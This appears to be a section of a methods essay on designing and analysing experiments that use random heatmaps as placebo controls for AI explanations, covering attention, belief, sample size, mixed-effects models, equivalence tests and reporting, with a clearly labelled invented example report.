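Comparing the columns gives the effect of belief, and comparing the rows gives the effect of content. If real highlights beat random ones in the left column but not in the right, people benefited from real highlights only when they believed in them. Two of the four descriptions are false, so this design needs more deception than an ordinary random-heatmap control.

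People don't necessarily absorb what they are told in the instructions. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) gave 64 people a letter-recognition task and told them an AI would adjust the pace to their stress levels, although there was no AI. The researchers told 31 people that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and told the other 33 that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress. Both groups still expected to do better with it.

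In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description. Those who could continue without understanding it expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who first had to pass a comprehension check expected only about three more, which was indistinguishable from zero, though they still expected to be faster. A study that discloses random highlights without such a check may therefore find that disclosure has little effect because many people missed it. Letting people reread the instructions and try again avoids excluding those who fail.

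### Attention and the position of the marks

If highlights work by directing attention, they should help people find things inside the marked area and make them miss things outside it. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2017) describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues (1993) that found both effects. Radiology residents briefly inspected chest X-rays on which a circle marked one region. The tumours appeared inside the circle on only half the trials, so the circle did not indicate whether a tumour was present. Residents still got better at telling tumours from other spots inside the circle and worse at detecting tumours outside it. Neither belief in the machine's answer nor general effort would produce both changes.

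A study that reports only average performance can miss such an effect. Suppose random marks cover the useful part of a case with probability *s*. People gain *a* points when that happens and lose *b* points when it doesn't, so the average effect is

$$sa - (1-s)b.$$

If random marks cover the useful part 20% of the time, a gain of 10 points when they cover it and a loss of 2.5 points when they miss it cancel out on average. The random group would then match the no-explanation group even though every mark affected people.

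Experimenters can test whether marking the useful part of an item affects performance by splitting the random group's results by where the marks fell. They should draw a new map for each participant, so that some people see an item's useful part marked and others see it unmarked. Comparing people on the same item matters because a large object is more likely to get a random mark and is also easier to recognise.

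The same approach works for text. Each participant reads a passage in which a random half of the sentences are highlighted, then answers questions about all the sentences. If highlighting redirects attention, participants should do better on the highlighted sentences and worse on the others than people who read the passage without highlighting. If it makes them read more carefully, they should do better on both.

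Varying when the highlights appear could also help separate attention from belief. Zheng and colleagues (2004), whose study Kneusel and Mozer also describe, found that highlights had little effect when they appeared after a radiologist had already interpreted the image. When the highlights appeared together with the image, radiologists performed worse, mainly because they missed unmarked targets. Highlights shown later can't steer the first look, but they can still lead people to believe that the machine's answer has a sound basis. If random highlights raised agreement just as much when shown after people had inspected a case, attention would be an unlikely cause.

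Eye tracking can confirm that marks change where people look. Drew and colleagues (2012) had people search for a letter T among Ls in cloudy displays resembling mammograms, with 75% of the targets marked. The marks narrowed the area people searched and made them less likely to notice unmarked targets. But a change in gaze doesn't prove that attention changed people's decisions. In the nurse-scheduling study described earlier, explanations attracted people's gaze without significantly changing how much advice they accepted.

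### Random shading without a machine's answer

Kneusel and Mozer's own experiments come closest to testing random highlights without also giving people a separate answer to follow. In the first, 25 people had up to 15 seconds to click on all ten 2s in a grid of 100 handwritten digits. A simulated classifier shaded the digits, with darker ones supposedly more likely to be a 2. The classifier's quality varied from trial to trial, and at the lowest quality the shades were random.

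| Shading | Time to find five targets | Time to find eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 seconds | 11.41 seconds |
| Random | 7.67 seconds | 11.52 seconds |
| Weakly informative | 7.38 seconds | 10.67 seconds |

People were about a tenth of a second slower with random shading than with no shading on both measures. When they had to find eight targets, they were significantly faster with weakly informative shading than with random shading or none, though Kneusel and Mozer warn that they tried several measures before finding this difference. People could therefore use even poor information, but got no detectable benefit from the mere presence of shading.

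In a later experiment, 31 people searched grids that contained zero, one or two targets, and chose when to stop. Random shading appeared to make them miss more targets than no shading, although the paper reports no direct test of this comparison. The time they took to give up on an empty grid did not differ significantly between kinds of shading, which counts against the idea that random marks make people search more thoroughly.

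These results don't rule out an attention effect. Random shading made some targets stand out and others fade, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out. The faded targets were also physically harder to see, which is not true of words or objects that a heatmap leaves unmarked. Because people saw good and bad shading in a mixed order, they had little chance to form a steady belief about the classifier.

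### More careful work

The simplest way to test for effort is to remove the machine's prediction. If people who see random highlights without the prediction still do better than people who see only the case, they can't have done so by deferring to the machine. The hotel-review study had no such group.

The letter-recognition study provides some evidence that believing a machine is helping can by itself improve performance. Each participant did half the task with the sham AI supposedly switched on and half with it supposedly switched off, in an order that varied between participants. They answered correctly 90.07% of the time with it "on" and 89.35% with it "off", and their average response times were 604 and 611 milliseconds, respectively. The AI gave no advice, so participants can't have improved by agreeing with it.

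Kloft and colleagues examined this difference with a model that treats deciding as gathering noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. In their analysis, people with the sham AI gathered evidence faster and needed slightly more of it before answering. That looks like better concentration rather than haste. However, people did not rate the task as more demanding with the AI, and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, did not differ detectably.

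The effect is tiny and less certain than the regression suggests. The average difference in response time was 0.12 standard deviations, which is less than one standard error from zero with the 58 people in this part of the analysis. The effect looks clearer in the regression because the model allowed people to differ in their average speed but not in how they responded to the sham AI. Practice had a much larger effect, making people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

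Response times are worth recording but need careful interpretation. People shown random highlights may take longer because they are thinking harder about the case or because they are trying to make sense of the highlights. Checking whether slower people are more accurate doesn't help much, since they may differ in ability or have received harder cases. A better test is to fix the time, for example by showing every case for exactly 20 seconds before anyone can answer. If the benefit of random highlights then disappears, it probably came from the extra time.

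### Chess moves and retirement dates

Two experiments by Shymanski, Brue and Sen help tell effort apart from belief in advice, because only one gave people advice they could follow. In the chess experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, crowdworkers practised on up to ten puzzles and then took a five-puzzle test. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one.

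After a wrong move in practice, an agent recommended the right one. One group got only this recommendation. A second also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Nobody got help during the test. The score for each puzzle was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}.$$

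| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people with empty explanations scored significantly higher than people with none (p = 0.024). In the test, they scored significantly lower than people with actionable explanations (p = 0.024) and no better than people with none. This is roughly what we would expect if empty explanations worked through belief. They may have persuaded people to play the recommended move at once, which raised their scores until the recommendations stopped, whereas actionable explanations taught people something they could use on their own.

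The score combines moves and time, so solving a puzzle in two moves and 32 seconds gives 0.125, and so does solving it in four moves and 16 seconds. Empty explanations could therefore have made people more accurate, faster or both. Reporting moves and seconds separately would help to distinguish accepting the advice from working more carefully. The analysis also left out 44% of the test attempts, mostly because people hadn't finished them or had tried too many moves, though the share was similar in all three groups.

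In the social security experiment from *Beyond Satisfaction*, the agent's explanations appeared only after people had chosen claiming ages, so they had no advice to accept. Three groups of 63 people received actionable explanations, empty explanations or none. During practice, the average error was 3.36 years with empty explanations and 3.23 with none. In the test, it was 3.05 years with empty explanations and 2.87 with none. Actionable explanations reduced the test error to 2.52 years.

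Empty explanations seemed to help when people could act on a recommendation, but not when they had to work out the answer themselves. If hearing from an agent had made people work harder, the second experiment should also have shown some benefit. But the experiments used different tasks and participants, so this comparison is only suggestive. A single study that randomly varied whether the advice came before or after the answer would be more convincing.

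### A wish to please the experimenter

Participants often try to work out what a study is about. If one group sees brightly highlighted words and the questionnaire asks whether the highlights were helpful, the desired answer is fairly obvious. Guessing that answer should affect ratings more than decisions that earn participants money, because they lose nothing by adjusting a rating.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch and colleagues found a gap between what people reported and how they performed. They told online participants that an AI would choose word puzzles to suit them, in one version by analysing their webcam image. In the first experiment, these descriptions raised expectations compared with a group told it would get no support, but made no significant difference to error rates. In the second, people who believed in the webcam system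 rated their own performance more highly. They may have sincerely believed they had done better, so the gap doesn't prove that they were trying to please anyone.

Experimenters can separate sincere belief from politeness by varying the result they appear to want. Half the participants read that the researchers expect highlights to help, and the other half read that the researchers expect them to distract. A wish to please should move the two groups in opposite directions. The letter-recognition study came close to this test by describing its sham AI positively to some people and negatively to others. The description changed only one of the ratings. People who read the positive description agreed more that the AI had made the task easier (4.19 out of 7, against 3.36). Both groups also performed slightly better with the sham AI, whereas people eager to confirm a negative description should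 have done worse.

Another approach is to describe the study to people who don't take part and ask what result they think the researchers want. If they can't guess, the participants probably couldn't either. Anyone who deals directly with participants should also not know which group each participant is in. In the photocopier study, one experimenter knew the hypotheses and the other did not. People said yes more often to the one who did not. The analysis found no sign that the effect of the reasons differed between the two experimenters, but with so few people per condition, it could have detected only a large difference.

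### Borrowed explanations and language-model judges

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen and colleagues, 2026), the borrowed explanations raised confidence about as much as real ones did (3.90 and 3.95, against 3.81 with none), with no detectable gain in accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence.

The judges in this experiment were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. A language model has no eye movements to record, doesn't get bored and can't skim as a hurried crowdworker does. Its stated confidence may reflect patterns in human writing, where people with more information tend to sound surer. The result is a good reason to run the experiment with people, but it can't show which of the four causes would affect them.

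The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that real and borrowed explanations had equal effects. Their estimated effects on confidence were 1.10 and 0.68 units, respectively. The difference has a p-value of 0.12, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. The data are therefore compatible with identical effects, but also with most of the real explanations' effect coming from their content. The accuracy results are similarly imprecise. Even if all the judgments were independent, real explanations could plausibly have been anywhere from about seven points worse than borrowed ones to eleven points better.

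To argue that two effects are equal, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The social security study set this limit at half a year of error and found that people with empty explanations and people with none performed equivalently (p = 0.036). Its results on how much the explanations had helped were inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference between empty and actionable explanations (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.416).

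Two of the other experiments by Lukassen and colleagues fit the belief account somewhat better. In one, the judges saw explanations only with five worked examples, not with the case they had to assess. Their average confidence was 3.57 whether or not the examples included explanations, so explanations seem to matter only when they accompany the case being judged. In the other, the judges decided whether a forecast was reliable. Explanations raised the share of good forecasts they called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%, and the share of bad ones from 70% to 85%. The belief account predicts greater acceptance of both right and wrong answers. However, this experiment had no borrowed explanations, so the content could have persuaded the judges. The explanations of the bad forecasts gave sensible-sounding accounts of corrupted data.

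### A combined experiment

One experiment with six groups can test most of these causes together. Three groups see the machine's prediction and three don't. Within each set, one group sees no highlights, one sees random highlights described as the machine's reasons, and one sees random highlights described as random.

The outcome in all six groups is how often people give the machine's answer, which the experimenter can calculate even if they never see it. The effect of belief in the advice is then

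$$(A_{\text{machine, shown}} - A_{\text{random, shown}}) - (A_{\text{machine, hidden}} - A_{\text{random, hidden}}),$$

where *A* is agreement, the first subscript is the description of the highlights and the second says whether people saw the prediction. Suppose agreement is 73% and 66% in the two groups that see the prediction, and 52% and 51% in the two that don't. Calling the highlights the machine's reasons adds seven points when people can follow the machine and one point when they can't, which leaves six points for belief in the advice.

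The second bracket is needed because people who know that the marks are random may stop looking at them. The description then changes attention and effort as well as belief, and those changes should also appear when the prediction is hidden. The subtraction removes these changes only if they are about the same size with and without a prediction, which may not be true if people who see a prediction hardly look at the case.

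If random highlights described as the machine's reasons raise accuracy compared with no highlights in the groups that see no prediction, experimenters can separate attention from effort by checking where the highlights fell. A gain only on items whose useful part was highlighted points to attention, while an equal gain on all items, with longer response times, points to effort. Participants' wish to please the researchers could still inflate any of these effects, so half of each group should read that the researchers expect highlights to help and the other half that they expect them to distract.

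## Sample size, analysis and reporting

When random highlights produce part of a heatmap's benefit, the effect of the heatmap's content is smaller than the total benefit, so a study needs more participants to detect it. The hotel-review experiment shows how many more are needed.

### How many people each comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat that experiment and expects the published agreement rates: 64.4% with the label alone, 73.4% with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. The researcher will run two-sided tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of independent judgments per group:

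$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two expected rates. A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and adding 0.84 gives a study an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. For comparing real heatmaps with no explanation, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.168 + 0.229) / 0.143² = 152 judgments.

These judgments would have to come from 152 different people, but in this experiment each person makes 20. Someone inclined to follow machines will do so on most reviews, so that person's twentieth judgment tells the researcher less than a first judgment from somebody new. The usual correction multiplies the number of judgments by the design effect,

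$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 152 judgments become 442, and dividing by 20 gives about 23 people per group.

| Comparison | Difference in agreement | Independent judgments per group | Judgments after correction | People per group |
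|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real against none | 14.3 points | 152 | 442 | 23 |
| Random against none | 9.0 points | 411 | 1,193 | 60 |
| Real against random | 5.3 points | 1,014 | 2,940 | 147 |

Testing the content effect takes more than six times as many people per group as testing the total benefit, because the content effect is smaller and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference being tested. Adding a random-heatmap group of 23 people to a study designed for 23 per group would therefore give little power to detect the content effect.

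The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If the average agreement rate is 75%, it would mean that people's underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, but for students in the same class rather than judgments by the same person. A pilot can provide a rough estimate for the task being studied.

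Having each person review more cases reduces the number of people needed only to a limited extent. With 40 reviews per person instead of 20, detecting the content effect would still require about 124 people per group, and no number of reviews would bring that below about 101.

Published effects are also an unreliable basis for choosing a sample size. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating them as upper limits, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that effects in repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large as the originals. If the true content effect were half of 5.3 points, the experiment would need about 610 people per group. It is better to start from the smallest difference that would change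 someone's decision about using the heatmaps.

Many researchers skip this step or rely on a convention. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that more than 88% of quantitative user studies in the field gave no reason for their sample size. Others plan for a "medium" effect. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit-limit decisions, did this and arrived at 53 people per condition. For two groups, its medium effect is a difference of half a standard deviation. On the assumptions used here, the presence effect in the hotel-review experiment is about that size, but the content effect is only a third of a standard deviation. A study planned this way could therefore detect the placebo response but miss the effect of the information.

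The number of participants a study needs can depend heavily on the dataset. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for running such studies, applied the same power calculation to its accuracy results on two datasets and found that one required 154 participants and the other 22,395.

Detecting a difference in discrimination usually takes a larger sample than detecting one in agreement, especially when the machine is seldom wrong. If each person sees ten right and ten wrong machine answers, detecting a five-point difference in discrimination between real and random highlights would take about 210 people per group. If the machine is right 87% of the time, it would take about 470. Both figures assume agreement of around 75% and a correlation of 0.1, and they would rise if some people were much better than others at spotting errors.

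### Rechecking the hotel-review result

Lai and Tan reported p < 0.001 for the 5.3-point difference between real and random highlights. Each group had 80 people, who made 1,600 judgments in total. If all the judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 points. The difference would be 3.5 standard errors from zero, and p would be about 0.0004, consistent with the published result.

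The design effect applies here too. With a correlation of 0.1, it multiplies the standard error by √2.9, or about 1.7, raising it to 2.6 points. The difference is then only 2.1 standard errors from zero, and p is about 0.04.

| Within-person correlation | p, real against random | p, random against none | People per group to detect the content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | below 0.0001 | 51 |
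| 0.05 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 147 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 244 |

The presence effect would stay significant at the 5% level with any correlation up to about 0.37, whereas the content effect would lose significance at about 0.12.

Lai and Tan report using t-tests but don't say whether they compared individual judgments or each person's average. They let people take part only once to keep the groups independent of each other, but this doesn't make each person's 20 judgments independent. Comparing people's averages would have been valid, but to get p < 0.001 from 80 averages per group, those averages would need a standard deviation of no more than about 10 points. Chance alone would produce 9.5 points even if everyone had the same underlying tendency to agree. So either they treated the judgments as independent, or people in the same group were remarkably alike in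 their tendency to agree.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzes the accuracy data, but its results don't show whether judgments by the same participant are correlated. Its intervals extend about three percentage points either side of each estimate, as they would if the judgments were independent. Lai and Tan's paper names a website for the dataset. Anyone who had the individual judgments and a code for each participant could estimate the correlation instead of assuming it.

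Under the assumed correlation, the 95% interval for the content effect runs from 0.3 to 10.3 points, so the information in the real highlights may have mattered a lot or hardly at all. The interval for the presence effect is 3.6 to 14.4 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which only the presence effect would meet. Repeating the experiment with 80 people per group would give only about a 54% chance of detecting a true 5.3-point difference at the usual 5% level.

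### Testing real against random highlights directly

Researchers sometimes compare real and random heatmaps each with no explanation but not with each other. Testing whether a heatmap's content matters requires that direct comparison. Suppose real heatmaps raise agreement by six points over no explanation (p = 0.03) and random ones raise it by five (p = 0.08). Only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level, but this doesn't show that real heatmaps work and random ones don't. The two differ by one point, and in groups the size of Lai and Tan's, a direct test of that difference would give a p-value of about 0.7.

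The analysis also has to allow for differences between people and between cases. For a yes-or-no outcome such as agreement, a mixed-effects logistic model does both:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{agree})}{1 - P(\text{agree})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{random}} + \beta_{\text{real}} + \text{person} + \text{case}$$

The left side is the log of the odds that a person agrees with the machine on a case. The term β<sub>0</sub> is the baseline with no explanation, and β<sub>random</sub> or β<sub>real</sub> is added only for people who saw that kind of highlight. The person and case terms are random effects, which means the model treats these people and cases as samples from larger populations. The content effect is β<sub>real</sub> − β<sub>random</sub>, which the researcher should convert to percentage points for readers.

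*Explanation Navigator* used random effects of this kind for both participants and test questions. *Quality Without Usefulness* used a random effect for each electricity forecast but treated its two language-model judges as fixed, since two judges are too few to represent a population. In studies with human participants, the participants have to be random effects as well. A researcher who finds such models daunting can instead compare participants' averages with a t-test, although this ignores the variation between cases.

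That variation matters most in studies with few cases. Highlights may help on some photographs and mislead on others. If the content effect varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 10 points, its estimate from 20 photographs has a standard error of at least 10/√20, or 2.2 points, however many people take part. With 320 photographs, the minimum is 0.6 points. The model above assumes that highlights shift the log-odds equally on every case, so the researcher should also let their effect vary by case, which usually widens the interval.

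Comparing several attribution methods with the same random control raises the chance of a false positive. *Quality Without Usefulness* corrected for this with Holm's method, which tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a comparison fails. If three methods have p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, the first passes because it is below 0.05/3 = 0.017. The second fails because it is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so testing stops and only one method is significantly better than random highlights. Planning for the strictest threshold, 0.017, raises the required sample for the hotel-review content effect from 147 to about 196 people per group.

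Before collecting data, researchers should register one primary outcome and one primary contrast, normally real minus random highlights. Otherwise, a study with three groups and five outcomes leaves 15 possible comparisons to choose from, and one may well look impressive by chance. The registration should also state the exclusion rules, the sample size and the smallest difference that would matter. They can still report other comparisons, labelled as exploratory.

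### Showing that two conditions are equal

A non-significant difference between real and random highlights doesn't show that they work equally well. An equivalence test requires a bound on the difference, such as five points of agreement in either direction. The usual procedure tests whether the true difference is above −5 and whether it is below +5, each at the 5% level. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5.

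Establishing equivalence takes a large sample. For 80% power to show equivalence within five points, a study needs about 190 people per group, assuming that agreement is about 75%, the two kinds of highlight truly have the same effect, and each person makes 20 judgments with a correlation of 0.1. A bound of three points requires about 520 per group. Researchers shouldn't choose a generous bound to make the study affordable, because showing that two conditions differ by less than 15 points would be of little use when the total benefit is 14 points.

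*Quality Without Usefulness* shows that a null result can fall far short of evidence of equality. In its error-estimation experiment, the amount of information shown had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy (p = 0.81). The paper also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gives probabilities for different effect sizes. It defined a negligible effect as one that multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 0.84 and 1.20, and required a 95% probability that the effect lay in that range. When it compared the condition that included written explanations with the forecast alone, the probability was only 34.8%.

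The same standard applies to the claim that random highlights have no effect. A researcher who finds no significant difference between random highlights and no explanation still needs an equivalence test to rule out a placebo response.

### An interval for the share reproduced

In the hotel-review experiment, random highlights reproduced 63% of the gain in agreement. The rough interval given earlier, 44% to 81%, assumed independent judgments. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, describes Fieller's method, which gives a more reliable interval for a ratio of two uncertain quantities. For each possible share *s*, it asks whether the data are compatible with random highlights reproducing exactly that share of the gain. With three separate groups, the interval contains every *s* for which

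$$\big(Y_{\text{random}} - s\,Y_{\text{real}} - (1-s)\,Y_{\text{none}}\big)^2 \le 1.96^2\,\big(V_{\text{random}} + s^2 V_{\text{real}} + (1-s)^2 V_{\text{none}}\big),$$

where *Y* is a group's average and *V* is the square of its standard error. A spreadsheet can check every share in steps of one percentage point. With the assumed correlation of 0.1, the interval for the hotel reviews runs from 30% to 98%. The placebo's share of the gain could thus have been under a third or almost all of it.

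When *s* is 100%, the formula becomes the direct test of real against random highlights, so the interval includes 100% whenever the content effect is not significant. It also includes 0% whenever the presence effect is not significant.

The method gives a finite interval only when the total gain differs significantly from zero. Otherwise the interval is unbounded, because the ratio's denominator could be zero. For discrimination in the hotel-review data, the interval excludes no value. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes that any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on resampled data, has this weakness.

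When real heatmaps lower the outcome, the share is misleading even if it is precise. If real heatmaps reduce accuracy by five points and random ones by four, the share is 80%, which a careless reader could read as the placebo producing 80% of the benefit. In that case, only the separate effects make sense. Franz also warns that the stated confidence level is no longer reliable if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite. It is better to decide in advance which shares to report, and to write "unbounded" when the interval is.

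### What to report

Reporting guidelines exist for related kinds of research. CONSORT-AI covers randomised clinical trials of AI systems, and SPIRIT-AI covers their protocols. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) notes, however, that published trials still omit much of what they should report. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for standard reporting in user studies of explanations. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* apply to any randomised experiment on people using AI, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

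The closest model for describing the control itself is *TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2020), a 13-item checklist from medicine for reporting placebo treatments. It cites a review in which only 8.2% of drug trials and 26.7% of other trials described their placebo adequately. In one of its examples, some trials of the flu drug oseltamivir used a placebo containing a bitter substance, presumably to imitate the drug's taste. That substance can itself upset the stomach, so the trials may have underestimated the drug's stomach problems. A random heatmap that misleads people distorts a comparison in a similar way, and readers can judge the risk only if they know exactly what participants saw.

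A report of a random-heatmap study should therefore:

- Give the full recipe for the random highlights, including any random seed and whether each case or each participant got a new map.
- Describe the real and random highlights side by side, with their area, number of regions, colour range, position or word type, and average overlap. Howick and colleagues recommend this layout for placebos.
- Show several pairs of real and random maps for the same input, picked at random rather than by hand.
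- Print the instructions and practice examples for every group, along with the pay and anything people learned about the machine's accuracy.
- Say how many people in each group thought that the highlights were random.
- State how many people entered each group, how many dropped out and how many the researchers excluded, with reasons. The results should appear both with and without the exclusions.
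- Give every group's agreement separately for right and wrong machine answers, plus discrimination, accuracy and the machine's own accuracy on the same cases.
- Report the presence effect, content effect and total benefit with 95% intervals, whether or not they are significant.
- Name the exact statistical model, as Rong and colleagues advise, and the unit of analysis. The estimated within-person correlation belongs here too, so that the next team can plan with a real number.
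- Explain the sample size, link to the preregistration and list any departures from it.
- Release all the maps with a record of who saw which one, together with the inputs, the anonymised individual judgments and the analysis code.

The following specimen uses invented figures:

> The study randomly assigned 468 US crowdworkers who had passed a comprehension check to no explanation, random highlights or real heatmaps. Eighteen left before the end (7, 5 and 6, respectively), leaving 150 people in each group, and no one else was excluded. Everyone saw the machine's answers to 20 cases from a pool of 200, and half of those answers were wrong. The random highlights were real maps shuffled between cases, with a new shuffle for each person. The preregistered primary outcome was agreement with the machine, and the primary contrast was real heatmaps minus random highlights. The smallest difference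 of interest was three points. Real heatmaps raised agreement by 4.0 points compared with random highlights (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8, p = 0.04). Random highlights raised it by 7.0 points compared with no explanation (3.0 to 11.0), which was 64% of the gain from real heatmaps over no explanation (32% to 98%). For discrimination, the interval for this share was unbounded. The analysis used a mixed-effects logistic model with random effects for people and cases, and the within-person correlation was 0.10. When asked how the highlights had been chosen, 31 people in the random group and 24 in the real-heatmap group answered "at random". These estimates apply to crowdworkers using the system for the first time, and experienced users may respond differently.

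| | Agreement | When the machine was right | When it was wrong | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65% | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 55% |
| Random highlights | 72% | 76% | 68% | 8 points | 54% |
| Real heatmap | 76% | 82% | 70% | 12 points | 56% |
| Presence effect | +7 (3.0 to 11.0) | +6 (1.6 to 10.4) | +8 (3.3 to 12.7) | −2 (−6.4 to 2.4) | −1 (−3.2 to 1.2) |
| Content effect | +4 (0.2 to 7.8) | +6 (2.0 to 10.0) | +2 (−2.6 to 6.6) | +4 (−0.2 to 8.2) | +2 (−0.1 to 4.1) |
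| Total benefit | +11 (7.1 to 14.9) | +12 (7.8 to 16.2) | +10 (5.3 to 14.7) | +2 (−2.3 to 6.3) | +1 (−1.2 to 3.2) |

In this invented study, real heatmaps raised agreement by 11 points in total but accuracy by only one point, because the machine was wrong half the time. The content effect on agreement is significant, but its interval includes values well below three points, so the effect may be too small to matter. A paper that reported only the total rise in agreement would make the heatmaps seem much more helpful.

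### Judging a study that has no random group

Most published heatmap studies compare real heatmaps only with no explanation or with another method. Readers can't reconstruct the missing random-heatmap group, but they can often work out how much of the reported effect a placebo response might explain. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested short written explanations, but it is a convenient example because the published results include how often participants agreed with right and with wrong advice.

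1. Check what the comparison group saw. If only the explained group saw the machine's prediction, the result says nothing about the explanation.

2. Split the gain in accuracy into a part from agreeing more and a part from discriminating better, using the formula from the hotel-review analysis. In the used-car study, the machine was right 75% of the time, and explanations raised overall agreement by about 4.1 points and discrimination by 2.4. The extra agreement accounts for about 2.1 points of the three-point gain in accuracy, and better discrimination for 0.9. If a study with two possible answers reports only accuracy, overall agreement *A* and the machine's accuracy *p*, agreement with wrong answers is ½ × [1 − (accuracy − *A*)/(1 − *p*)]. Rounding can distort this figure badly when the machine makes few mistakes.

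3. Compare the rise in agreement with known placebo responses. Random highlights raised agreement by nine points in the hotel-review experiment, so a similar response could cover the whole 4.1-point rise in the used-car study. Other tasks have shown no such response, which means that this comparison can raise doubts about a result but can't refute it.

4. See whether the benefit appears only when the machine is right. Müller found that this was the usual pattern when people judged the images themselves rather than the AI. It is what one would expect if heatmaps mainly make people follow the machine, although a heatmap that points to the right place would produce it too.

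5. Correct the p-value if the analysis treated repeated judgments as independent. Dividing the number of standard errors by the square root of the design effect is enough for a rough check. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, a published p-value has to be below about 0.0008 to remain below 0.05.

6. Look for other evidence that the content mattered. It is more convincing if accurate heatmaps helped more than inaccurate ones, or if people who had trained with heatmaps did better on new cases without them.

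If the study fails these checks, the safest reading is that people did better when they saw heatmaps, for reasons the experiment can't identify.
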